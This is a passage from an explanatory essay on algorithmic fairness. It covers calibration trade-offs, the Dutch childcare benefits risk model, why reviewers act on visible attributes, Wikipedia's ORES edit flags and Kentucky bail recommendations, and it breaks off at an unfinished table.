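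The theorem assumes that the reviewer sees only the group and the score, that she knows the true probabilities, and that she cares only about what she decides and whether the person really is a problem. Morgan and Pass describe her as "forced to be discriminatory", but she is forced only because she cares about nothing else in their model. A judge who values treating like cases alike, or who obeys a law against using race, has a reason not to discriminate that the model leaves out.

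"Discriminatory" here means only that the decision depends on the group. The theorem doesn't show that such decisions are lawful or right, and it isn't evidence about how real reviewers behave. It also doesn't apply when the reviewer can't tell a person's group, as when the marketplace hid nationality.

### What calibration removes

Morgan and Pass also prove that predictive parity is enough to remove an accuracy-seeking reviewer's reason to consider the group. If a score means the same probability in each group to within ε, ignoring the group worsens her results by at most a factor of *e*^2ε. Calibration is stricter because it also requires the score to equal the actual probability. A score of 0.60 that meant 45 percent in both countries would have predictive parity but would not be calibrated.

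This makes calibration the most useful sense of "neutral" for the argument about displayed attributes. If reviewers suspend more sellers from A than from B at the same calibrated score, they can't defend themselves by pointing out that A has more fraud. Even with a calibrated score, reviewers may suspend sellers from A more readily because they dislike people from A, have mistaken beliefs about them, or count the base rate twice.

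Calibration removes the good reason to consider nationality only when the reviewer sees the exact score and has no other evidence. Many screens show a category instead. Suppose "high risk" covers calibrated scores of 45 and 75 percent. If nationality A has 100 sellers at 45 and 200 at 75, while nationality B has 200 at 45 and 100 at 75, then sellers labeled "high risk" have an average risk of 65 percent in A and 55 percent in B. Nationality is informative here even though the scores are perfectly calibrated, because the reviewer can't see the exact score.

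Other evidence can have the same effect. A reviewer who reads the seller's documents may find that a certain kind of invoice is easier to forge in one country than in the other, and calibrating the score alone doesn't rule that out.

Calibration may also not be a kind of fairness. Morgan and Pass regard it as a standard of accuracy. Giving every seller from A a score of 20 percent and every seller from B a score of 10 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but it would judge people only by where they come from. In the marketplace, the developers could calibrate the flag only by using nationality, so the score was no longer attribute-blind.

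### Why a score can rarely have both

Suppose the developers want a flag that means a 50 percent chance of fraud in both countries and catches 80 percent of the frauds in each. In A it would catch 160 frauds, so it would also have to flag 160 of the 800 honest sellers, or 20 percent. In B it would catch 80 frauds and flag 80 of the 900 honest sellers, or about 9 percent. The software would flag honest sellers from A more than twice as often as those from B.

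A score cannot be neutral in every sense when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule for flags, which is that a flag equally reliable in both groups can have equal false-alarm rates only if its missed-case rates differ. For numerical scores, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) compares calibration with two "balance" conditions, which require the average score of the bad cases to be the same in each group, and likewise for the good cases. All three can hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The paper also considers statistical parity, which requires the overall average score to be the same in each group. When base rates differ, statistical parity conflicts with calibration and with the two balance conditions taken together. *Fairness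 in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also concludes that a score cannot meet every fairness criterion at once.

The dispute over COMPAS was largely about which of these definitions should count. ProPublica objected to the unequal rates of false alarms, while Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for black and white defendants. Morgan and Pass put the recorded rates of reoffending at 56 percent for black defendants and 42 percent for white defendants, and with a gap that large, both sides' figures could be accurate.

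*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing a fairness measure according to the purpose of the decision. It favours equal false-positive rates for detention, where a mistake locks up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. But a judge deciding whether to detain someone often reads a score too, so a bail tool seems to need both. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against treating equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

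*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution by applying the two requirements to different outputs. The scores must be calibrated, and the yes-or-no classifications made by applying a cut-off to them must have equal error rates. This is possible in the marketplace, where the calibrated scores are 50 and 31 percent for flagged sellers from A and B, and about 6 and 3 percent for unflagged ones. With a cut-off of 25 percent, a reviewer would suspend only the flagged sellers, and her error rates would be equal in both countries. With a cut-off of 40 percent, she would suspend only the flagged sellers from A, and the error rates would differ. The solution therefore depends on the reviewer using a suitable cut-off. A reviewer who weighs the two kinds of error differently may choose another one and make the error rates unequal, even without looking at nationality.

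### A score that used nationality: Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal resembles the situation de Laat worried about. A risk model selected applications, and officials then reviewed them on a system that also showed each applicant's nationality. But the model used nationality too, so the bias cannot be attributed only to showing it to officials.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. A missing signature could be enough for officials to stop the benefit and demand all of it back, which often came to tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty blames the risk model, but also harsh rules and pressure on the tax authorities to recover enough money to pay for their fraud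 checks.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in its July 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The benefits office trained the model on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, to score each application between 0 and 1. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand every month, and payment could be delayed until they had finished. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority could document this indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax administration said it dated back to 2013. Not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough on its own to get an application selected.

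The authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, partly because it was cruder than it needed to be. Foreign parents were entitled to the benefit if they lived lawfully in the Netherlands. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality had the same right as a Dutch parent, but the model gave the French parent a higher score. An indicator based on lawful residence would have predicted entitlement better and depended less on nationality. Evidence that the scores were calibrated for Dutch and foreign applicants would not have resolved this objection.

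Amnesty went further and called the model racial profiling, whereas the authority found too little evidence of racial discrimination. The government told Amnesty that asking whether someone was Dutch did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and the government's position seems hard to defend, since the indicator separated Dutch citizens from everyone else.

The benefits office dropped the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. Nationality could also affect the score through another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office used to work out how long someone had been in the country. The state secretary for finance acknowledged in a letter to parliament that this indicator was linked to nationality (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). According to the letter, officials manually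 checked about 79,000 people whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019, in childcare and housing benefits combined. People without Dutch nationality, single people and people on low incomes were overrepresented among them. In November 2021, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) held the finance minister responsible for three unlawful uses of nationality, including its use in the model.

The officials who reviewed the selected applications had a legitimate reason to look at nationality, because it helped determine which residence rules applied. But they could not see which indicators had produced a high score, so they had no way of knowing that the model had already counted a foreign applicant's nationality, and even a careful official might count it again. The authority's findings concern how the office used the data and do not establish whether officials treated foreign applicants more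 harshly at the same score.

Staff also used nationality independently of the model. Amnesty International reports that after an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, staff investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The office's quick scan found no link between nationality and misuse of the benefit, and suggested that the cases were more likely connected by location.

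## Why a reviewer acts on a visible attribute

An official may count nationality a second time because they don't know the score already accounts for it. Reviewers can also respond to an attribute because of their beliefs or feelings about a group, or because they give the decision little thought. These causes may lead to decisions that look the same, but a remedy for one can do nothing for another.

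### Four causes

The most defensible cause is a correct belief about how groups differ. Our marketplace reviewer may know how much more fraud sellers from country A commit than sellers from country B. Unless the score fully reflects that difference, she makes fewer mistakes by considering nationality, as Morgan and Pass's theorem implies. Telling her the real fraud rates wouldn't change her decisions, because she already knows them. A better score or a fuller file would make her rely less on nationality, because the more she knows about a particular seller, the less the group average adds.

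A reviewer might think that A's sellers cheat four times as often as B's when they really cheat twice as often. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, attribute such errors partly to stereotypes and partly to a lack of information. They add that experience may not correct these errors, because people often get little feedback on their decisions. A reviewer who suspends nearly every seller from A never finds out how many would have traded honestly. Correct figures should shrink the gap in how she treats the two groups but not close it, because A's sellers do cheat more often.

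A reviewer's dislike or favour towards a group affects how likely fraud must be before he acts. He might suspend local sellers at a 50 percent chance of fraud and foreign sellers at 40 percent, even though he understands the percentages. Correct figures and extra time should make no difference to him. More evidence about a seller helps only when it puts the case beyond doubt.

Finally, a reviewer with a few seconds to decide may react to whatever stands out, such as a flag beside the seller's name or one of Huggle's coloured squares, without any view about what it predicts. Giving the reviewer more time or making the attribute less prominent should weaken this reaction.

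| Cause | Correct figures about the groups | Fuller information about the individual | More time | Less prominent display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | No change | Smaller gap | Smaller gap if she reads more of the file | No change |
| Exaggerated beliefs | Gap moves to what the facts support | Smaller gap | Smaller gap if she reads more of the file | No change |
| Dislike or favour | No change | Smaller gap only in clear cases | No change | No change |
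| Quick reliance on what stands out | Little change | Little change unless she has time to read it | Smaller gap | Smaller gap |

These are predictions about pure types, and one person can easily combine several of them.

### Why decisions alone don't reveal the cause

Suppose one reviewer suspends any seller whose chance of fraud she puts above 50 percent, but mentally adds ten points to the scores of sellers from A. Another takes every score as it stands, but suspends sellers from A above 40 percent and sellers from B above 50. The first acts on a belief about sellers from A and the second on a dislike of them, yet they suspend exactly the same shops. Bohren and colleagues use the term "isodiscrimination curve" for the set of beliefs and preferences that produce the same amount of discrimination. Records of decisions can at best show which curve a reviewer is on, not how much of her discrimination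 comes from belief and how much from preference.

Researchers often try to identify a reviewer's motive from outcomes. If the suspended sellers from A prove to be frauds less often than those from B, researchers may infer that the reviewer is prejudiced against A. This inference assumes that she knew the real fraud rates. Bohren and colleagues reviewed papers on discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that about 62 percent distinguished dislike from statistical reasoning, while fewer than 7 percent allowed for mistaken beliefs.

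In their own experiment, participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 workers who had answered a set of questions, and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave the worker's country, gender and age, along with trivia such as a preference for tea or coffee, but not the worker's results. Employers offered Indian workers 2.14 points more than American workers, although the Americans had scored 0.65 points higher. When asked to estimate the scores, the employers put the Indian workers 2.72 points ahead, a mistake large enough to explain the whole difference in pay. Anyone who assumed that the employers had accurate beliefs would have attributed the difference to prejudice against Americans.

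The researchers then told the employers each group's real average and asked for ten more offers. The advantage of Indian workers halved, to 1.07 points, but the gap between men and women grew from 1.05 points to about 1.7. Men had scored 3.32 points higher on average, and the employers had guessed a gap of only 1.89, so the correct figures gave them a reason to discriminate more. Someone who wants to reduce disparity should therefore find out whether reviewers overestimate or underestimate the gap between groups before correcting them.

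Bohren and colleagues give two more reasons for caution outside the laboratory. First, the figures may be biased, because the people who record outcomes may treat groups differently. The paper cites evidence that police officers are more likely to record a speed below the true one when the driver is white. A marketplace that told reviewers its recorded fraud rates would pass on any bias in its past investigations. Second, a correct figure can draw attention to a gap between groups, so that reviewers give the gap more weight even though they now believe it is smaller.

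### Haste and attention

Psychologists distinguish quick, automatic choices from slow, deliberate ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether people favour their own group more when they choose quickly. They asked 981 Americans to pick four films from a list on which a named stranger recommended each film. The researchers randomly assigned names that signalled race and gender, so the recommenders' identities had nothing to do with the quality of the films. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that showed milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and a clock that showed only minutes.

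Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. This fits the idea that a conspicuous name influences people most when they don't stop to think, but a second experiment with 753 white men did not replicate the result. Their preference for their own group was 0.5 points among hurried participants and 0.8 points among unhurried ones, and neither figure was statistically significant. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a preference of more than two points.

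The difference between hurried and unhurried participants in the first experiment, 1.7 points, is also small for a study of that size. Agan (2025) and several colleagues have since registered a larger version with 1,600 white men in each comparison, in which some of the hurried participants were to have only one minute. The researchers calculate that even this version can reliably detect only differences of at least 2.1 points. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results. The evidence so far that haste increases this kind of favouritism is suggestive.

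Agan and colleagues also trained recommendation programs on the choices from their first experiment. The program trained on hurried choices ranked films from a participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. A score trained on moderators' snap decisions could pick up the same bias, which adds to de Laat's worry about patrollers whose verdicts became training data.

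The researchers then looked for the pattern on Facebook. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher, even among posts that users said they wanted to see equally. The researchers found no such gap in Facebook's friend suggestions. People reported making more considered choices about friends than about posts, as the theory requires, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

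Even a clear effect of haste would not prove that people were acting on reflex. Agan and colleagues argue that if participants had used the names as information about the films, the names should have mattered to unhurried participants too. But someone with no time to read a review has more reason to rely on the name above it, so haste can strengthen the effect of beliefs about a group.

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2013), in *Attention Discrimination*, model this combination. In a simplified form, a reviewer's estimate is

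(1 − *a*) × group average + *a* × what the file indicates,

where *a* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the attention she pays to the file. Suppose she believes that 20 percent of sellers from A are frauds and 10 percent of sellers from B, and two sellers have files that each point to a risk of 5 percent. If she skims them, with *a* at 0.2, she puts the seller from A at 17 percent and the seller from B at 9. If she reads them closely, with *a* at 0.8, she arrives at 8 and 6 percent. Her beliefs about the two countries haven't changed, but the gap has fallen from eight points to two.

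Reviewers also don't necessarily give every file the same attention. Bartoš and colleagues answered Czech job and apartment advertisements under names that suggested the ethnic majority or the Roma or Asian minorities, and recorded whether recipients opened the applicant's CV or personal website. Employers invited 13 percent of applicants with majority names to an interview, 8 percent of those with Roma names and 5 percent of those with Asian names. They were also least likely to open the CVs of applicants with Asian names. Landlords offered viewings to 78 percent of majority applicants and 41 percent of minority applicants, but were more likely to open the minority applicants' websites. The 2016 version of the study, which covers two countries, reports the same contrast between jobs and housing.

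In the model, the contrast comes from what the reader gains by reading closely. An employer rejects most applicants, so reading the CV of someone she expects to be weak will rarely change her decision. A landlord accepts most applicants, so he needs to look closely only at those he doubts. A marketplace that leaves most shops open resembles the landlord, so its reviewers would check distrusted foreign sellers' files more thoroughly than local sellers' files. De Laat's overinspection could arise this way without hostility or reflex.

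The model also implies that the earlier a reviewer learns about a stereotyped attribute, the more it affects what she reads afterwards. Moving nationality from the top of the screen to the end of the file could therefore help even a reviewer who acts entirely on her beliefs, which is an exception to the "no change" predictions in the table. The field experiments do not test this because they always revealed the name at the start.

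### When a blind score leaves a wider gap

If developers suspect that reviewers exaggerate a difference between groups, removing the attribute from the score can backfire. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show why in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, using a model of a reviewer who sees the individual's group whether or not the score includes it, and who combines the score with her existing beliefs.

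In their simple example, the score is an average of past cases. Suppose the marketplace wants to predict how many complaints a seller will receive per 1,000 orders. An attribute-blind score gives the reviewer the average for all past sellers. A group-specific score gives her the average for past sellers from the same country. The model needs five quantities:

- δ is the gap between the two groups' averages that the reviewer believes in before she sees a score.
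- Δ is the real gap.
- *n* is the number of past cases behind the score, half of them from each group.
- σ² is the variance of individual cases around their own group's average.
- τ² is the variance of the reviewer's belief about each group's average. A large τ² means that she is unsure of her beliefs.

With the attribute-blind score, the gap in her decisions stays at δ. With the group-specific score, the expected gap is

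(σ²δ + (*n*/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (*n*/2)τ²).

This is a weighted average of the believed gap and the real one. A rational reviewer gives more weight to whichever source is more precise. Her belief about a group has variance τ², while an average of *n*/2 past cases has variance σ²/(*n*/2). More past cases, or more doubt about her beliefs, move her estimate closer to the real gap, Δ.

Suppose the reviewer expects 60 complaints for sellers from A and 50 for sellers from B, so δ = 10. The real averages are 58 and 54, so Δ = 4. Let σ² = 100 and τ² = 4. If the group-specific score is based on 50 past sellers, 25 from each country, each country's average has a variance of 100/25 = 4. That equals τ², the variance of her own belief, so her estimates move halfway towards the data, to 59 for A and 52 for B. The gap is now 7. With 450 past sellers, her estimates move nine-tenths of the way, to 58.2 and 53.6,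 and the gap is 4.6.

The attribute-blind score shows her only that the overall average is 56, when she expected 55. Sellers attract slightly more complaints than she thought, but she can't tell which country's sellers are responsible, so she raises both estimates equally. If the score is based on 50 sellers, her estimates become 60.5 and 50.5, and the gap is still 10. More data would improve her estimate of the overall average but would not correct her belief about the gap. This assumes she is equally unsure about both groups. If she knew much less about B, she would raise her estimate for B more, and the gap would change.

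In this example, if the software made the decisions alone, the blind score would produce no gap and the group-specific score would produce a gap of 4. When a reviewer with exaggerated beliefs makes the decisions and can see nationality, the blind score leaves a gap of 10 and the group-specific score based on 50 sellers leaves a gap of 7. The blind score would look better in an audit of the software, even though it leads to more unequal decisions with this reviewer. If the marketplace also hid nationality from the reviewer, and nothing else on the screen revealed it, the blind score would again produce no gap.

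The reversal happens only if the reviewer exaggerates the difference between the countries. A reviewer who first believed the two countries were identical would believe in a gap of 2 after seeing the group-specific score based on 50 sellers, and a gap of 3.6 if it were based on 450. The score also wouldn't prevent bias that comes from dislike, because a reviewer who knows the real averages can still apply a harsher threshold to A.

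De Laat's patrollers, unlike the reviewer in this model, add their own suspicion to a score that already counts anonymity. A marketplace reviewer who did the same would start from the group-specific averages of 58 and 54, add her believed gap of ten points, and get a gap of 14. If she added it to the blind average, the gap would be only 10. Whether to include the attribute in the score therefore depends on whether reviewers update their beliefs in light of the score or adjust the score to fit what they already believe. To update their beliefs, they need to know that the score takes the attribute into account and roughly how much data it is based on.

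### Testing the model on guesses about maths scores

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea by asking people to guess how others had done in a six-question maths test. In their preregistration (2022), they planned to recruit 1,250 American adults, each of whom would judge up to 12 test-takers. Participants always saw each test-taker's gender and age, and whether he or she had a four-year college degree. They earned more for accurate guesses.

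An automated assistant also gave participants the average score of earlier test-takers. Some participants saw an average for men and women together, and others saw an average for only the gender of the person they were judging. The researchers also varied whether the average was limited to people in the same age range, to people with the same age range and education, or to neither group. They predicted that gender-specific averages would raise the guesses for women relative to those for men.

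The plan was to copy a set of profiles and switch every test-taker's gender in the copy, so that the men and women being compared would otherwise be alike. In a talk on a later version of the work, Gillis (2025) reported that the experiment confirmed that excluding protected characteristics from a decision aid can have unintended consequences for fairness. The summary of the talk doesn't include the size of the effect.

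Correcting reviewers' beliefs about groups does not ensure that they treat similar people alike. The blind assistant gives a man and a woman with matching profiles the same number, so any difference in the guesses must come from the participants. The gender-aware assistant can give the two different numbers, and a participant who trusts those numbers will guess differently for each. A designer who wants guesses to match the groups' real averages might choose the gender-aware assistant, while one who wants equal treatment of matched individuals might not.

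The participants were members of the public recruited online, and their guesses had no consequences for the test-takers. Judges and fraud investigators have more experience and more at stake, which could make their beliefs more accurate or just more firmly held. The later version that Gillis presented models the reviewer's preferences as well as beliefs. It supports a similar but guarded conclusion, that leaving group information out of the score may fail to reduce disparities and can increase them in certain contexts.

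The assumption that reviewers update rationally is also doubtful. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information. If reviewers are equally overconfident about groups, they will behave as though τ² were smaller than it should be. With τ² at 1 instead of 4, the group-specific score based on 50 past sellers would reduce the marketplace reviewer's gap only from 10 to 8.8, and reducing it to 7 would take 200 sellers.

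## Unequal treatment at equal scores: Wikipedia moderators and bail judges

Unlike volunteers in an online experiment, moderators and judges leave records of real decisions, and researchers can use these to see how reviewers treat members of different groups who received the same score. If reviewers decide against one group more often, the difference is a gap at equal scores. At a score *s*,

gap(*s*) = Pr(adverse decision | score *s*, group A) − Pr(adverse decision | score *s*, group B).

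The marketplace's reviewers suspended 700 of 1,000 sellers from one country and 500 of 1,000 from another, a gap of 20 percentage points, even though all the sellers scored 0.60.

The argument about displayed attributes depends on something more specific, a display effect, which is the change in decisions that results from showing the attribute while everything else stays the same. Measuring it requires finding out what reviewers would decide about the same sellers with nationality hidden. Suppose they would suspend 640 sellers from the first country and 500 from the second. The gap would be 14 points, so showing nationality would account for only 6 of the original 20. The other 14 would come from something else on the screen, such as buyers' complaints, missing invoices or names that still revealed the sellers' nationality.

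If the score isn't calibrated within groups, cases with equal scores can also differ in actual risk, which may explain part of a gap in decisions. A gap will also appear if a strict reviewer handles most of the sellers from one country and a lenient reviewer handles most of the sellers from the other, even if neither reviewer cares where sellers come from.

### Wikipedia edits on either side of a line

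De Laat predicted that patrollers would give anonymity too much weight, but he had no measurements. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used data on millions of edits to study RCFilters on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. This tool puts coloured dots beside suspicious edits in the list of recent changes. The dots depend on a score from ORES, a machine-learning service that estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". Moderators have to switch RCFilters on, and by default they see only the orange and red dots.

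The same list always shows who made the edit, by username or, for unregistered editors, by IP address. A red username means the editor hasn't created a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Most committed editors create one early on, so a red name suggests a newcomer.

Edits with a dot are worse on average than edits without one, so comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of the dot with the effect of bad editing. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off. For example, if edits that score more than 0.30 get a yellow dot, an edit that scores 0.301 gets one and an edit that scores 0.299 doesn't, though the first is hardly any worse. If moderators revert edits just above the cut-off much more often than edits just below it, the dot is the likely reason.

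In practice, there are too few edits exactly at the line, so the researchers took those within 0.03 of it and allowed for the fact that reverts become more common as scores rise. Their model was

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*_w + *α*₁(*s* − *c*) + *τF* + *α*₂(*s* − *c*)*F*.

Here *p* is the probability that another person reverts the edit within 48 hours, *s* is the edit's score, *c* is the cut-off, and *F* is 1 if the edit has a flag and 0 if it doesn't. The term *α*_w adjusts for differences between language editions. The coefficients *α*₁ and *α*₂ describe the gradual rise in reverts, which can be steeper on one side of the cut-off. The effect of the flag is *τ*, the sudden jump at the cut-off.

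The design assumes that editors can't choose which side of the line their edits fall on, and that nothing else changes at that score. The researchers consider it very unlikely that many editors craft their edits to evade ORES. The second assumption is less secure at the "very likely damaging" line, because some editions run bots that revert edits above it.

The results for the two lower lines are below. The percentages are the model's predictions for English Wikipedia edits right at the line, but the size of each jump comes from all 23 editions.

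| Line | Editor | Reverted without a flag | Reverted with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

At the lower flagging threshold, moderators reverted unflagged edits by unregistered editors almost three times as often as unflagged edits by registered editors with about the same score. At the higher threshold, the ratio was more than two to one. Moderators were also about as likely to revert an unregistered editor's unflagged edit as a registered editor's flagged edit at the lower threshold.

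Flags narrowed the gap from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9 at the lower line and from 18.0 to 5.7 at the higher one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in "overprofiling". In their view, moderators had been overlooking doubtful edits by registered editors until the dots drew attention to them. Flags also raised an unregistered editor's chance of being reverted, so treatment became more equal but not more lenient.

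At the "very likely damaging" line, the pattern reversed. A flag raised the odds of a revert by 43 to 62 percent for unregistered editors and by 11 to 49 percent for registered ones. This result deserves less weight because of the bots and because only around 395,000 edits fell near this line, compared with 14 million near the "maybe damaging" one.

### Red usernames and disputed reverts

The researchers repeated the analysis for registered editors with and without a user page, and this time the flag widened the gap. At the "maybe damaging" line, moderators reverted 5.6 percent of unflagged edits by people without a user page and 4.0 percent of those by people with one. For flagged edits, the rates were 18.1 and 7.4 percent, so the gap grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

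TeBlunthuis and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that moderators may not be especially suspicious of people without a user page to begin with, which would fit the small gap among unflagged edits. But they acknowledge that this doesn't explain why a flag should affect these people more. They also suggest that a flag can replace some visible signals and reinforce others. A moderator might overlook a red username until a flag draws attention to the edit, and then treat the name as confirmation that something is wrong. An IP address is harder to miss, so moderators may have been reacting to it even without a flag.

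The researchers found no clear difference at the two higher lines, but these results are inconclusive because few people with user pages make edits that score so badly. They made about 1 percent of the edits near the "likely damaging" line and only 687 edits near the "very likely damaging" line.

More reverts are not necessarily bad, since many of these edits do damage articles. To find out whether flags led to more mistakes, the researchers counted disputed reverts, in which a third person undoes the revert. For unregistered editors, the disputed share of reverts fell slightly at the "likely damaging" line, from 3.08 to 2.81 percent, and at the "very likely damaging" line, from 3.33 to 2.92 percent, with no clear change at the "maybe damaging" line. For editors without a user page, the researchers detected no effect at any of the three lines.

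These figures suggest that the additional reverts were at least as sound as the others. But they are a weak measure of error, because a bad revert counts only if somebody notices and undoes it. If a casual visitor's small correction to an obscure article is reverted, there may be nobody to restore it. The study's estimates were also too uncertain to establish whether flags reduced disputed reverts more for unregistered editors than for registered ones.

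### What a biased score does to these results

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared ORES's predictions with people's judgments of whether edits were damaging, and found that ORES was biased against unregistered editors and, to a much smaller extent, against registered editors without a user page. It overestimated how much damage they did. Prejudice among the people who judged the edits is an unlikely explanation, because the labelling software did not show them who had written an edit. However, the developers also trained ORES on edits by established editors that they assumed to be harmless.

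If ORES overstates the damage that unregistered editors do, their edits are better on average than registered editors' edits with the same score. A moderator who judged edits only by their quality would therefore revert fewer of them, but moderators reverted many more. So if ORES was also biased near the lines, the gap at equal scores understates how differently moderators treated edits of equal quality.

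Bias in the score makes the narrowing harder to interpret. The researchers argue that this bias can't have produced their main result because it should have had the opposite effect. But it could have contributed, for example if flags lead moderators to open every edit above the line. If the unregistered editors' edits are better, moderators will then find less to revert among them, and the jump in reverts will be smaller. The flag would appear to reduce overprofiling even if it had no effect on how moderators regarded people without accounts.

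The researchers make clear that the study cannot isolate the effect of displaying registration status. Near a score threshold, chance largely determined which edits received a dot, but it did not determine who had an account. Unregistered editors may make different kinds of edits from registered ones, in ways that a moderator can see but the ORES score doesn't capture. Every moderator could also see whether the editor was registered, so there are no decisions made without that information for comparison. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend experiments that vary both the flag and the visible signals.

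They also tried to compare moderation before and after Wikipedia introduced ORES, but revert rates fluctuated too much for them to detect a change. The study therefore shows what happens to an edit when its score crosses a threshold, but not whether unregistered editors were better off after Wikipedia adopted the system.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Mistakes do more harm in a bail court than on Wikipedia. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. A judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay it, so he spent the next 83 days in jail before his trial.

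Kentucky is useful to researchers because in 2011 it changed what judges heard about a defendant without changing how it calculated the score. The score came from a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a defendant got seven points if the alleged offence was committed while another case was pending, and two for having no verified local address. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. A court official phoned the judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, but not the exact score. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

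In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. About 90 percent of cases qualified, but judges had previously granted this "lenient bail" in only about a third of them. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases that the recommendation covered with high-risk cases that it didn't, before and after the law. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but did not rise in the same way among high-risk defendants.

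This increase may not be entirely due to the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright separated the two effects by looking at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, a score of 13 rather than 14 raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, when there was no recommendation, the same difference in score raised it by 6.5 percentage points. That earlier effect reflects the change of label from "high" to "moderate" and the lower number of people with felony convictions on the moderate side. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

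Some of the 6.2 points could still come from judges who started using the risk levels only when the law made them. To estimate how many cases this involved, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides and only the label changes. Moving to the low-risk side of that line was worth 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges responded to the label equally strongly whenever they used it, they must have been using it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). The effect of the recommendation alone, in percentage points, is then

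*R* = 6.2 − 0.20*L*,

where *L* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Since *L* can't be more than 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1 points, *R* must be between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge looks bad if somebody she released commits a crime, but nobody can prove she made a mistake if she jails a person who would have behaved well. A judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. The data fit this theory but don't directly measure what judges feared.

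### Why white defendants gained more

An earlier version, Albright (2024), also compares defendants by race, which the main text of the 2025 version does not. The law increased the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants. In a single model of all 142,089 cases, the difference was a statistically significant 8.0 points.

Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same number of points received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. Among defendants the recommendation covered, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than Black defendants with the same score. There was no consistent gap among high-risk defendants in either period.

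Differences in scores explain only part of the overall disparity. Black defendants had more points on average, 6.4 compared with 5.3, so fewer of them qualified for the recommendation. If every judge had followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 percentage points.

Kentucky's recommendation had the opposite effect from Wikipedia's flags, which narrowed the gap between registered and unregistered editors. The flags made moderators stricter, mainly with the group they had treated leniently. The recommendation encouraged judges to be more lenient, and white defendants benefited most.

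One possible reason is that judges know things about a case that the score leaves out. Two defendants can both have seven points, one because he allegedly committed an offence while another case was pending, and the other because he has a misdemeanour record, a history of drug abuse, and no verified address or means of support. A judge could reasonably treat them differently. Albright adjusted for most items on the checklist and for the seriousness of the charge, but the data don't include the description of the incident that judges heard from the police report.

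Still, such facts would have to explain why the gap appeared only after the law. If the police reports about Black defendants were more alarming at the same score, judges should have treated those defendants more harshly before the law too. Such details may have begun to matter only when judges had to decide whether to override a recommendation. The comparison also relies on less than three months of decisions from before the law, because Kentucky had revised the checklist in March 2011.

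Differences between judges are a better explanation. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the figure is above 30 percent. Imagine two judges who each decide 100 cases in which the recommendation is lenient:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Share given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|---|
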